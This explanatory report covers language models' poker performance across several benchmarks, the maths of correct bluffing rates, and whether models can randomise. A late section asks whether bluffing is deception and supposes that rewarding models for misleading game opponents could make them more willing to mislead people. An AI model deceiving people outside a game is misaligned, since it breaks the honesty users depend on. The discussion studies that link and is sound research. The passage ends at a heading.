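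GPT-5.3 loses chips to GTO Wizard AI three times as fast as a strong professional usually wins them from other humans, which is 5 bb/100. These rates don't show how GPT-5.3 compares with professionals, who would probably lose to GTO Wizard AI as well. Provost and colleagues tested no human players. Slumbot, the strongest competition program of 2018, is a better reference point because it also played GTO Wizard AI, losing 19.4 bb/100. The best language models of early 2026 therefore seem to lose about as fast as Slumbot, though the comparison is loose because GTO Wizard AI may have improved since 2022.

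Losses fell from 136 for GPT-4 to 16 for GPT-5.3 in under three years. Li and colleagues, who built PokerSkill, ran two newer models against the same opponent in April and May 2026. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 scored −13.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored −17.0, with standard errors of 2.5 and 2.8. Written expert guidance cut these losses by about half, but that result doesn't show how well the models play unaided. GPT-5.5's improvement on GPT-5.3 is smaller than the standard error of the difference, so it may be a small gain or none.

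### What the program's style of play hides

Even a perfect player would score only around zero on this scale, because GTO Wizard AI plays close to an equilibrium strategy, which does not lose on average. GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* advertises that every major language model has taken the test and none has won, but a perfect player could win only through whatever small errors the program still makes.

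Some serious faults also lose no chips against this opponent. Suppose GTO Wizard AI bets 100 chips into a pot of 100 on the last round and is bluffing one time in three. Ann holds a hand that beats only a bluff. If she calls, she wins 200 a third of the time and loses 100 two thirds of the time, which averages zero, the same as folding. She can fold this hand every time and do no worse, because the program does not adapt and keeps bluffing one time in three. An opponent who noticed that Ann always folds would bluff every time and take the pot.

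Provost and colleagues call Ann's habit a frequency mistake, meaning a reasonable action taken too often. An expected-value mistake is an action that loses chips even against a perfect opponent, such as calling with a hand that beats nothing. Their benchmark counts only expected-value mistakes. They suspect that language models also make many frequency mistakes, because a model tends to play a given hand the same way each time, whereas an equilibrium strategy would mix actions.

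A score of −16 means that GPT-5.3's exploitability is at least 16 bb/100, and it may be far higher. The score also doesn't measure whether GPT-5.3 could take advantage of a weak player, since it never played against one.

Because the opponent is fixed, a model tested in May can be compared with one tested in March even if the two have never played each other. This works only while the opponent stays the same, so a reader comparing scores from different months should check the leaderboard's column for the version of GTO Wizard AI.

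### Winnings from other language models

*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) introduced the poker part of Game Arena as a test of how well models infer opponents' hands and adapt to their styles. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had every pair of ten models available in February 2026 play 20,000 hands, or 900,000 in all, with stacks of 100 big blinds. Each model saw the history of its 100-hand match and, after every hand, both players' cards, even when someone had folded. Human players rarely get that much information, and it lets a model find an opponent's habits much faster.

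| Model | bb/100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 40 to 54 |
| o3 | +29.7 | 22 to 38 |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 15 to 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 12 to 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 6 to 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +5.5 | 0 to 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | −18 to −2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15.2 | −19 to −11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19.2 | −27 to −10 |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | −103 to −87 |

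Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues sort the models into a top tier of three, a middle tier of three and a bottom tier of four. GPT-5.2 is clearly ahead of every other model, and GPT-5 mini is far behind all the others. The interval for Grok 4 overlaps those of both o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the line between the top and middle tiers is partly a matter of judgment.

A positive score in this round robin means only that a model did better than this pool, so GPT-5.2's 47 bb/100 does not show that it plays better than a strong professional, even though it is nine times a strong professional's win rate. Chips only move between the players, so the ten scores add up to zero. GPT-5 mini alone accounts for two thirds of all the losses, and the other nine models average +10.5. Gemini 3 Flash made a small profit but still scored below that average. Without GPT-5 mini, the same nine models playing the same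 way would have averaged zero. Its losses inflated the other scores, much as Llama 4's did at PokerBattle.ai.

In the same games, GPT-5.2 won most of its matches against every opponent, between 57% and 76%. o3 lost only to GPT-5.2, winning 42% of their matches, and split evenly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 won 59% against Sonnet and 48% against o3. Each pair played 200 matches of 100 hands, so each percentage has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, and any result from 43% to 57% could be a tie.

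A player's win rate can be a poor guide to its chip total, because it can win many matches by a little and lose a few by a lot. GPT-5 mini lost more chips than the rest of the bottom tier combined, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash. It also lost matches often against most of the other models.

### Why Grok 4 is third in one test and near the bottom of the other

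Three of these models also played GTO Wizard AI.

| Model | Against the ten-model pool | Against GTO Wizard AI |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | +27 | −60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +18 | −22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15 | −30 |

Grok 4 beats Gemini 3 Pro by 42 bb/100 in the pool but trails it by 30 against GTO Wizard AI. Luck does not explain either gap, since the two models' intervals in the pool are far apart and the gap against GTO Wizard AI is about three and a half standard errors. Grok 4's raw result against GTO Wizard AI was −86, worse than its adjusted result.

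Judging by the pairwise results, Grok 4 probably placed third because of big wins in favourable pairings. It won more than half its matches against only three of its nine opponents, but one of the three was GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches, the most lopsided result in the tournament. Grok 4's overall score is the average of its win rates against the nine opponents, so those rates add up to about 244 bb/100. If it had broken even with the other eight models, a win rate of 244 bb/100 against GPT-5 mini would have been enough for third place. Such rates do occur against bad players, since GTO Wizard AI won 241 bb/100 from the bot that always checks or calls. The real split was surely less extreme, but Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues reach the same conclusion about Grok 4's high score.

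Grok 4 re-raised before the flop far more often than any other model, a habit that wins chips from opponents who fold too often but loses them to opponents who defend correctly. Suppose Bob raises to 3 big blinds, and Grok 4, which has already posted 1, re-raises to 10 with a poor hand. It risks 9 more to win the 4 already in the pot. For simplicity, suppose also that it loses the 9 whenever Bob does not fold. If Bob folds three times in four, the re-raise earns 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 9 = 0.75 big blinds more than folding. If he folds half the time, it does 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 big blinds worse than folding.

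Gemini 3 Pro has the opposite habit, folding more hands before the flop than any other model in the pool. Losses from folding too much are limited (the folding bot scored −65), whereas calling or raising too much can lose several hundred bb/100. A bad player who folds too much therefore scores better against GTO Wizard AI than one who calls or raises too much. In the pool, however, Gemini 3 Pro's folding gave the blinds to every opponent that raised often, and GPT-5 mini raised with almost every hand.

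Other differences between the two tests could also affect the scores. With 200 big blinds instead of 100, re-raising with a poor hand leads to bigger pots, which would add to Grok 4's losses against the program. Only Game Arena prompts models to exploit an opponent, and the history and revealed cards help them do so. The reasoning settings may also differ, since Game Arena used each provider's defaults. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, and they probably account for some of the 87 bb/100 between Grok 4's two scores. But unlike the weak-opponent explanation, none of them explains why Grok 4 failed to beat most of the pool under the pool's own conditions.

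Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues published every hand, so readers can recompute the ranking without GPT-5 mini and see how far Grok 4 falls. Reporting a second ranking without the weakest player would be good practice for any round robin.

OpenAI's largest reasoning models lead both tests, and Claude Opus 4.5 is ahead of Gemini 3 Pro in both. The results differ for a model with an extreme style.

### Ten players at one table

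Heads-up play forces a player to contest a wide range of hands because they post a blind every hand. At a table of ten, a player posts the two blinds, 1.5 big blinds in total, once every ten hands. Folding everything then costs 15 bb/100, compared with 75 heads-up. The player can therefore wait for good cards, and should, because nine opponents are more likely than one to include someone with a better hand.

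Vals AI ran this version with the firm Graphite Digital, testing 17 models at ten-seat tables over 20,000 hands in games of 100 hands each. The results date from 23 December 2025. GPT-5.2 came first with a rating of 1131.8. It entered many hands, bet steadily and won most often when the cards were shown. Gemini 3 Flash played few hands and rarely raised. With this tight style it came third at a full table but sixth out of ten in the heads-up pool. DeepSeek V3.2, which came seventh heads-up with a loss, had a strong rating of 1090.3 here. Llama 4 Maverick did badly because it played many hands passively and then folded them.

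Some of this contrast comes from the scoring. Vals AI uses TrueSkill, which estimates each player's skill and the uncertainty in that estimate, then updates both after each game from the finishing order. A player who keeps folding while four others knock each other out finishes in the top six without winning a chip, but the same strategy loses in a heads-up match with resetting stacks.

Ratings start at 1000, and the gaps between models are smaller than they look. With TrueSkill's standard settings, a 41-point lead, such as GPT-5.2's over DeepSeek V3.2, means finishing ahead in about 57% of games. Each of the 17 models has played about 120 of the 200 games. Vals AI notes that GPT-5.1 placed seven positions below its predecessor GPT-5 and describes GPT-5.2 as a recovery. With so few games, that drop could just as well be chance, since the same model's final chips varied widely when only the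 shuffle changed.

*Poker Arena* (2026) adds a reason to distrust any single ranking from tournament results. It ran seven models through 50 sessions of no-limit Hold'em and scored each on nine skills, including bet sizing and use of table position. Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips, $15,730, and finished first in 14 sessions, when seven equally good players would average about seven each. It ranked only fifth on the average of the nine skill scores. *Poker Arena* treats this as a failure of chip rankings, but the skill scores could also be at fault. A higher average score did not win more chips in this tournament, and nobody has shown that it generally does.

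### Scores for the models of late 2026

The newest poker figures come from Game Arena, which has changed its method. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports poker data up to 8 October 2026, covering 28 models, 29,932 matches and about three million hands. A scheduler stops adding matches between two models once the results show with enough confidence which is better, so pairs averaged 79 matches instead of the full 200. Even so, poker took almost three quarters of the money spent on a suite of ten games, about a million dollars.

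The score is now an Elo rating, the kind chess players use, in which only the difference between two ratings matters. It depends only on who won each 100-hand match, not by how much. A model like Grok 4, with huge wins over a weak opponent and middling results elsewhere, loses most of its advantage under this rule.

| Model | Score | Test | Date of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 439 | Game Arena, Elo | to 8 October 2026 |
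| GPT-5.6 Sol | 417 | Game Arena, Elo | to 8 October 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 412 | Game Arena, Elo | to 8 October 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 379 | Game Arena, Elo | to 8 October 2026 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 377 | Game Arena, Elo | to 8 October 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 bb/100 | GTO Wizard AI | April to May 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 bb/100 | GTO Wizard AI | April to May 2026 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1131.8 | Vals, TrueSkill | 23 December 2025 |

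GPT-6 Astra is rated 62 points above Gemini 3.7 Flash, so it should win about 59% of their matches. With a standard deviation of 130 bb/100, that requires an edge of roughly 30 bb/100. Astra's 22-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol corresponds to winning 53% of matches and an edge of about 10 bb/100. The average model has played around 2,100 matches, so the difference between two ratings has an error of about 20 points. Astra's first place is therefore borderline, and the differences between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and between Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, are too small to rank one above the other.

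Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 appear to have no published poker score. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Plomecka and colleagues' combined ranking across ten games, but 11 of the 39 ranked models have no poker results, and strength at other games is a poor guide to strength at poker. In the February tests by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro was first at chess and eighth of ten at poker. More recently, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had almost the same combined rating, but Opus 5 won most of the board games between them and Sol won at poker by 118 matches to 82. Sol also used more than twice as many reasoning tokens per turn at poker, so its win may reflect effort as well as ability.

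No GPT-6 or Claude Fable model has a published score against GTO Wizard AI. In June 2026, GTO Wizard's live leaderboard was described as updating hourly but had no rankings yet. The Game Arena ratings can't substitute for these scores. They imply that GPT-6 Astra should beat GPT-5.5 in about 54% of matches, but it could do so either by playing closer to equilibrium or by learning GPT-5.5's habits from the revealed cards, and only the first would improve on the score of −13.2 against GTO Wizard AI. Testers who need a score for a newer model will have to pay for the test themselves. In March 2026, testing GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting over 5,000 hands cost $1,915.

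## Testing whether a model bluffs at the right rate

To tell whether a model bluffs too much or too little, a tester needs a standard to compare its play with, because a win rate against a fixed opponent does not show this. On the last round of betting, when no further card can change the result, the tester can calculate this standard with simple arithmetic.

### The right rate on the last round

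Suppose the pot holds P chips and Ann has a middling hand. Bob has either a hand that beats hers or a worthless one, and he bets b. If Ann calls, she wins P + b when he is bluffing and loses b when he is not. If f is the share of Bob's bets that are bluffs, calling gains her on average

f(P + b) − (1 − f)b

Folding gains her nothing, so the two choices are equal when

f = b / (P + 2b)

For Bob, a bluff wins P when Ann folds and loses b when she calls. If she calls with probability c, a bluff gains him (1 − c)P − cb on average. Checking the worthless hand gains him nothing, so his two choices are equal when

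c = P / (P + b)

| Bet | Bluffs as a share of all bets | How often the other player should call |
|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| The pot | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Twice the pot | 2/5 | 1/3 |

At any other rates, one player can gain by changing strategy. If Bob bluffs less often than f, Ann should fold every time, and then he should bluff more because every bluff succeeds. If he bluffs more often than f, she should call every time, and then he should stop bluffing. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that if an equilibrium strategy uses two actions in the same situation, both must be worth the same, or the player would drop the worse one.

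The ratio of bluffs to strong bets is b/(P + b), which is easy to confuse with the share of all bets that are bluffs. For a pot-sized bet, the ratio is 1/2, or one bluff for every two strong bets, so a third of all bets are bluffs.

A simplified poker game by the mathematician John von Neumann provides a check. Each player puts in one dollar and receives a random number between 0 and 1, and the higher number wins. The first player may bet, and the second may then call or fold. *von Neumann and Newman Pokers with Finite Decks* (2024) gives the solution for a bet of two dollars, the size of the pot. The first player bets with numbers below 1/9 or above 7/9, and the second calls with numbers above 5/9. Bluffs are therefore a third of all bets, as in the table. The second player calls 4/9 of the time instead of half because a low number sometimes wins when the first player checks instead of betting,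 so a bluff has to earn slightly more than zero.

The formula for f must be applied more carefully in real poker. Strong players check some strong hands as a trap, and *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy* (2019) finds this even in a ten-card game. Before the last round, weak hands may still improve, so a player can bet more of them. The right rate there has to come from a solver, a program that computes an approximate equilibrium.

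### Kuhn poker, where the whole answer is known

Harold Kuhn published a three-card poker game in 1950 that is small enough to solve by hand. The cards are a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and the first player checks or bets one chip. After a check, the second player may check or bet. If both check, the higher card wins. A player facing a bet calls or folds.

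*AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on learning to exploit weak poker play, lists the full equilibrium, in which the first player may choose any a from 0 to 1/3.

| Situation | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player opens: chance of betting | a | 0 | 3a |
| First player has checked and faces a bet: chance of calling | 0 | 1/3 + a | 1 |
| Second player after a check: chance of betting | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
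| Second player facing a bet: chance of calling | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

The pot is 2 and the bet is 1, so a quarter of bets should be bluffs. Both players bet the Jack a third as often as the King, which gives exactly a quarter. A player facing a bet should call two thirds of the time. When the first player bluffs with the Jack, the second player is equally likely to hold the King or the Queen. They always call with the King and call a third of the time with the Queen, which averages to 2/3.

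The value of the game is easiest to find at a = 0, where the first player always checks. The six possible deals are equally likely. In one of them, the first player has the Queen and the second has the Jack. The second player checks two thirds of the time, and the first player wins 1. The rest of the time the second player bluffs. The first player calls a third of those bluffs, winning 2, and folds to the others, losing 1, so the average result against a bluff is zero. This deal is therefore worth 2/3 to the first player.

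| First player's card | Second player's card | First player's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 |
| Jack | King | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | +1 |

These add up to −1/3, and dividing by six gives −1/18 of a chip per hand. Every other a gives the same value.

Now suppose the first player follows the equilibrium with a = 1/3 except when holding the Jack. The next table compares three habits.

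| What the first player does with the Jack | Result against an equilibrium opponent | Result against a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Bets a third of the time | −1/18 | −1/18 |
| Never bets | −1/18 | −2/18 |
| Always bets | −1/18 | −5/18 |

If the first player never bluffs, the second player folds the Queen to every bet, which doubles the first player's losses from their equilibrium level. If the first player always bluffs, the second player calls every bet with the Queen, which raises the losses to five times that level. Neither habit increases the losses against the equilibrium opponent, who calls just often enough to make betting the Jack and checking it equally good.

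A low bluffing rate can be correct. At a = 0, the first player never bluffs, and nobody can exploit this because that player never bets the King either. A tester should therefore compare how often the model bets the Jack with how often it bets the King.

### Mistakes of value and mistakes of frequency

Both bad habits with the Jack are frequency mistakes, like Ann's habit of always folding to GTO Wizard AI's last-round bet. Folding the King to a bet is an expected-value mistake, or value mistake for short, because it loses 1 chip where calling would win 2. Opening with a bet when holding the Queen is also a value mistake. The Jack folds and the King calls, so the bet earns 1/6 of a chip less on average than checking.

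*Skill Issue* (2026) shows both kinds of mistake in one small model, Gemma. The paper tested whether models play games, including Kuhn poker, equally well in different languages. In Kuhn poker, Gemma bet the King at least 92% of the time in every language but bluffed with the Jack at most 2.4% of the time. It should have bluffed about a third as often as it bet the King, or roughly 31% of the time. It also bet the Queen between 42% (in Malay) and 63% (in Hebrew) of the time. An equilibrium opponent would win chips from the Queen bets made from the first seat, but nothing from the missing bluffs.

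Even a test meant to measure randomisation can miss frequency mistakes. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) scored three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters in Kuhn poker and four other small games. Its randomisation score measures how much value the model's actions lose against an equilibrium reference, compared with a player who acts at random. Across 180 combinations of model, memory setting, game and opponent, the models did clearly better than random in 100 and clearly worse in 39. But the actions an equilibrium mixes are equally valuable, so a model that bets the Jack every time loses nothing on this score.

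Measuring the distance from a single equilibrium has the opposite problem because, as Kingston and colleagues point out, it ignores all the other equilibria. In Kuhn poker, a first player who always checks would seem badly wrong when compared with the a = 1/3 equilibrium, even though always checking is also optimal.

### Tests that catch frequency mistakes

GTO Wizard AI never punishes a frequency mistake, and Provost and colleagues name opponent modelling as a future addition to their benchmark. Other fixed opponents can also be misleading. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that they can reward a player who profits from their particular flaws but is itself easy to exploit.

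In a small game, a tester can compute exploitability exactly. *NashPG* (2025), a paper on a training method for game-playing programs, describes the procedure. The tester records the player's probability for every action in every situation, then works backwards from the end of the game to find the strategy that wins most against those probabilities. Kuhn poker has only 12 situations, because the player can hold any of three cards in each of the four rows above.

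A language model does not supply those probabilities directly, so the tester must ask the same question many times. With 100 answers and a true rate of one third, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. A best response computed from these answers will exploit this noise as well as the model's real habits, so even a perfect player would look exploitable. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) avoids this by choosing the opponent's best response from half of the answers and measuring its winnings on the other half.

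Exact calculation is also possible for parts of Hold'em. Wang, Beardsell and colleagues did it for two last-round endgames, with pots of 5 and 37.5 big blinds, to check compact strategies they had distilled from a solver. Doing the same for a language model would be laborious. With five shared cards on the table, a player can hold any of 1,081 two-card hands, and the tester would have to ask the model about each hand at every point where it might act.

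For the full game, testers can only find a lower bound on exploitability. One way is local best response, which *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) uses. Before each decision, the exploiting program calculates the exact probability of every hand the tested player could hold. It then estimates the value of a few actions, such as folding, calling, betting the pot and going all-in, assuming both players check from then on, and picks the best. The method also requires knowing what the tested player would have done with every other hand it could have held.

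A simpler method is to use scripted opponents that each exploit one fault. A program that always calls last-round bets with middling hands wins from a model that bluffs too much, and one that always folds those hands wins from a model that bluffs too little. If a script wins more than an equilibrium player would in its place, the model's weakness is at least as large as the difference. The tester should hide earlier hands from the model, because it may otherwise notice the script and adjust, an ability that needs a separate test.

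### What models do in Hold'em

Provost and colleagues drew range charts, which are grids of the 169 kinds of starting hand, coloured by what the model does with each. When GPT-5.3 faces a raise in the big blind, it re-raises only its very best hands and calls with almost all the others. An opponent who noticed this could fold everything except strong hands to each re-raise, so GPT-5.3 would win little with its best cards. GTO Wizard AI does not detect this pattern and keeps calling as if some of the re-raises were bluffs.

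These charts are also why Provost and colleagues suspect that the models mix too little. The models seem to choose the best action for the hand they hold without considering what else they could have held. The pattern across the whole chart is better evidence for this than any single square, because a square may be based on only a few deals. If the charts come from the 5,000 benchmark hands, the model was in the big blind for about 2,500 of them and would have held a particular suited hand, such as a nine and an eight of the same suit, seven or eight times. A hand that the model re-raises 20% of the time would then often show no re-raises.

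Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues publish how each model in their February 2026 tournament responded to a raise when it was in the big blind. Each model played about 90,000 hands in that seat, so sampling error is negligible.

| Model | Re-raised | Called | Folded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 56.7% | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.4% | 57.0% | 7.6% |
| o3 | 34.3% | 43.8% | 21.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 31.1% | 45.5% | 23.5% |
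| DeepSeek V3.2 | 28.8% | 47.1% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 18.3% | 61.0% | 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 69.3% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 16.0% | 49.8% | 34.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.3% | 64.9% | 22.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 6.0% | 50.2% | 43.8% |

The prompt told all ten models to play close to equilibrium by default, and their re-raising rates ranged from 6% to 57%. Probably not all of them did so, but the spread alone does not prove this, because equilibrium can allow a range of rates. In Kuhn poker, for example, the first player's overall betting rate can be anything from 0 to 4/9 at equilibrium. Nobody has published how widely re-raising rates can vary at equilibrium in Hold'em, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues give no solver's rate for comparison.

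A tester also can't learn much about bluffing from a model's re-raising rate without knowing which hands it re-raised. Gemini 3 Pro re-raised about 80 of the 1,326 possible starting hands. If those were its best 80, its re-raises revealed that it had a strong hand, just as GPT-5.3's did. Grok 4 re-raised more than half of all hands, so some must have been below average, and its range charts show that it often re-raised even its worst hands. Some of that may have been deliberate, since the models could see each opponent's past cards and the prompt allowed them to exploit that information.

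For the last round, a tester can check the bluffing rate against the formula by collecting the model's bets of about the same size relative to the pot and counting how many it made with hands too weak to win if called. Telling a true bluffing share of 1/4 from the correct 1/3 takes about 250 such bets.

The "Bluffing / Deception" score in *Poker Arena* does not compare a model's bluffing rate with a correct one. It counts a bet after the flop as a bluff if the hand had less than a 35% chance of winning. The score then combines the share of bluffs that made everyone fold, the share that a language-model judge considered intentional, how favourable the shared cards were, and a term for how often the model called with weak hands. This last term rises as a model bluffs less. Grok 4 got the highest score, 0.83, based on six bluffs, four of which worked. Those six were 5.5% of its bets and raises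 after the flop, far below the quarter or third that the formulas require on the last round. The comparison is rough, because the 5.5% includes earlier rounds and tables of up to seven players.

### Whether a language model can randomise

A player can bluff at the right rate without randomising. If Bob could hold any of 20 worthless hands on the last round, he can always bluff with ten of them and never with the other ten. Ann sees only the bet, so she faces the same decision as if he had tossed a coin with each hand. If a range chart shows that a model always plays a given hand the same way, that is therefore a fault only if its bets as a whole contain the wrong share of weak hands, as GPT-5.3's re-raises do. A player can't avoid randomising like this in Kuhn poker, because there is only one Jack to bluff with.

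Language models pick each word by a random draw from a probability distribution, but this doesn't guarantee that they can randomize at a requested rate. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls. On some of their tasks, the model preferred its first choice by odds of over a million to one. The temperature setting controls how far the draw spreads beyond the most likely word. Raising it flattens such odds, but reaching 70/30 would take a temperature of about 17. At the service's maximum of 2, the odds would still be about 1,100 to 1.

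Temperature is the wrong control for bluffing rate because higher settings push every choice towards an even split, while a player may need to bluff a third of the time in one situation and a tenth in another. At temperature 0, the model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so its measured bluffing rate in one exact situation will be close to 0% or 100%.

In November 2026, Foster found the same failure in six models newer than GPT-4o. Foster told each model to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise, using nine probabilities from 1% to 99%. When the probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the more likely letter, and GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies. At 50%, Gemini chose the letter given the stated probability 35% of the time when it was listed first and 67% when it was listed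 second.

A model that behaves this way in Kuhn poker would never bluff with the Jack, even if it identified one third as the right rate. If it played first and rounded every probability in the a = 1/3 equilibrium to the more likely action, a best-responding opponent would win 1/6 of a chip per hand from it, three times its expected loss at equilibrium.

Foster then gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. The table shows the average gap between the stated probability and the model's actual rate, in percentage points.

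| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 |

Even perfect randomising would show a gap of about 2.5 points for the first three models and 1.3 for the others, which answered more questions. So with the tool, all six models follow a stated probability almost perfectly. The test did not include the largest current models.

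Showing the models their own earlier choices did not fix the problem. At 50%, five of the six came close to an even split, but they did it by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. An opponent who noticed that pattern could predict most of their moves, so a tester should check the order of a model's bluffs as well as their number.

Choosing the right probability for an action is a separate skill from acting at that rate. To test the first skill, Wang, Beardsell and colleagues asked eight model configurations to state how often a solver would take each action with a given hand after the flop. On average, their probabilities were off by 21 percentage points per action, and the action they rated most likely matched the solver's in 57% of cases. GPT-5.5 on low reasoning did best, with an average error of 16 points.

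Foster tested how models choose probabilities with a game in which one player wins more by matching the other's choice and the other wins more by not matching. Raising the first player's prize for one kind of match should not change how often that player picks each option, because each player's equilibrium mix depends on the other's incentives, just as Bob's bluffing rate depends on Ann's. Without the tool, all six models chose the option with the bigger prize at least 95% of the time when that prize was at its largest, much as human subjects had in an earlier experiment. In the replies that Foster read, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Claude Haiku 5.5 worked out the equilibrium mix and then argued for a single action.

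The random-number tool was available in this game too, but some models ignored it. Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of decisions with the larger prizes, while Claude Haiku 5.5 used it nearly every time. An opponent could still earn 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the models. Against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the gain was indistinguishable from zero.

Neither GTO Wizard's benchmark nor Game Arena gave the models a tool for making random draws, so a wrong bluffing rate in those tests could come from a bad plan or from failure to carry out a good one. A tester can distinguish the two by running the model once as usual and once with a harness that takes the model's probability for each action and makes the random draw.

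### Whether a bluff is a lie

Lying is asserting something one believes to be false so that someone else will believe it. A bet is a legal move that asserts nothing, and everyone at the table knows that some bets are bluffs. At equilibrium, bluffing hides a player's cards without giving the opponent a false belief. If a third of Bob's pot-sized bets are bluffs and Ann knows it, she correctly gives each one a one-third chance of being a bluff.

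Researchers disagree about whether to call bluffing deception. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) describes bluffing in Kuhn poker as an element of deceptive behaviour. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) argues that game-playing programs bluff as a by-product of optimal play, without psychological manipulation. *Poker Arena* treats intentional bluffing as a measure of deception and relates it to research on models that mislead their users. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues list belief updating and risk as poker's main demands and list deception only for Werewolf, a conversation game in which players have secret roles and some must lie to survive.

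Bluffing can be read as a warning sign because a model may do it by predicting what another player will wrongly believe and then acting to profit from the error, an ability that would also help it lie. This argument is strongest for bluffs that create a false belief, such as when a player re-raises only with strong hands for an hour and then re-raises with a weak one. Rewarding a model for misleading its opponents in a game might also make it more willing to mislead people elsewhere.

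But bluffs can occur without any of this. Counterfactual regret minimisation produces well-timed bluffs from running totals of chips won and lost, and a player who bets at random bluffs constantly. The judge in *Poker Arena* checks whether the model's written reasoning shows that it knew its hand was weak, which any competent player would know. The prompts in these tests also include an instruction to maximise winnings, and a model that follows it should bluff. A low bluffing rate isn't a sign of honesty either, since models that try to bluff a third of the time may never actually do it.

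A bluffing rate is therefore good evidence about how a model plays poker but very weak evidence about whether it would deceive anyone outside the game. Nobody appears to have compared the two behaviours in the same models. A tester could do so by adding a rule that players must answer truthfully when asked whether their hand is strong. Betting with a weak hand would still be a legal bluff, but a false answer would be a lie that breaks the rules.

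## Testing whether a model adapts to its opponent

Equilibrium bluffing protects a player against every opponent, but it wins nothing extra from one who folds too often. A player who adapts notices the folding and bluffs more. Testing a model for this requires an opponent with a known bias and a figure for how much a player can gain by exploiting it.

### What a known bias is worth

Suppose the pot holds P chips on the last round, Bob has a worthless hand, and Ann folds to a pot-sized bet 70% of the time instead of the equilibrium 50%. If Bob bluffs with a pot-sized bet, he wins P 70% of the time and loses P 30% of the time, so he gains 0.7P − 0.3P = 0.4P on average, compared with zero against an equilibrium opponent.

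An equilibrium player would not profit from Ann's habit overall. They bet two strong hands for every bluff, and each strong hand earns 0.2P less because Ann calls 30% of the time instead of 50%. Those two losses cancel the bluff's 0.4P gain. To profit, Bob has to bluff with worthless hands that an equilibrium player would check.

A tester can therefore measure adaptation as a difference between two win rates against the same biased opponent:

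gain = model's win rate − equilibrium player's win rate

The largest possible gain comes from playing the best response. If the pot is 10 big blinds and Bob gets one extra chance to bluff every 20 hands, fully exploiting this habit gains 4 big blinds per 20 hands, or 20 bb/100, which is four times a strong professional's usual win rate.

A positive gain against Ann does not prove that the model learned anything. A model that bluffs with every worthless hand would make this gain from the first hand, before seeing Ann fold, but would lose heavily to an opponent who calls too much. The tester also needs to run the model against such an opponent, and to run it without access to earlier hands.

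### How many hands it takes to learn

To tell a 70% folder from a 50% folder, Bob has to see how Ann responds to pot-sized bets. A two-sided test at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, needs about

n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / 0.2)² ≈ 47

responses. If Bob makes such a bet in one hand out of 20, that takes 940 hands. Even a habit that can show up in every second hand, such as folding to a raise before the flop, takes 94.

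Bob can start profiting much sooner, because he loses nothing by bluffing if Ann plays the equilibrium. He only has to rule out that she folds too rarely. Suppose he thinks she folds either 70% or 30% of the time and considers both equally likely. Every fold multiplies the odds in favour of 70% by 7/3, and every call divides them by 7/3. After seven folds and three calls, the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. The same ten responses favour 70% over 50% by only 2.3 to 1, so Bob can tell which way she errs but not by how much.

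### The risk in exploiting an opponent

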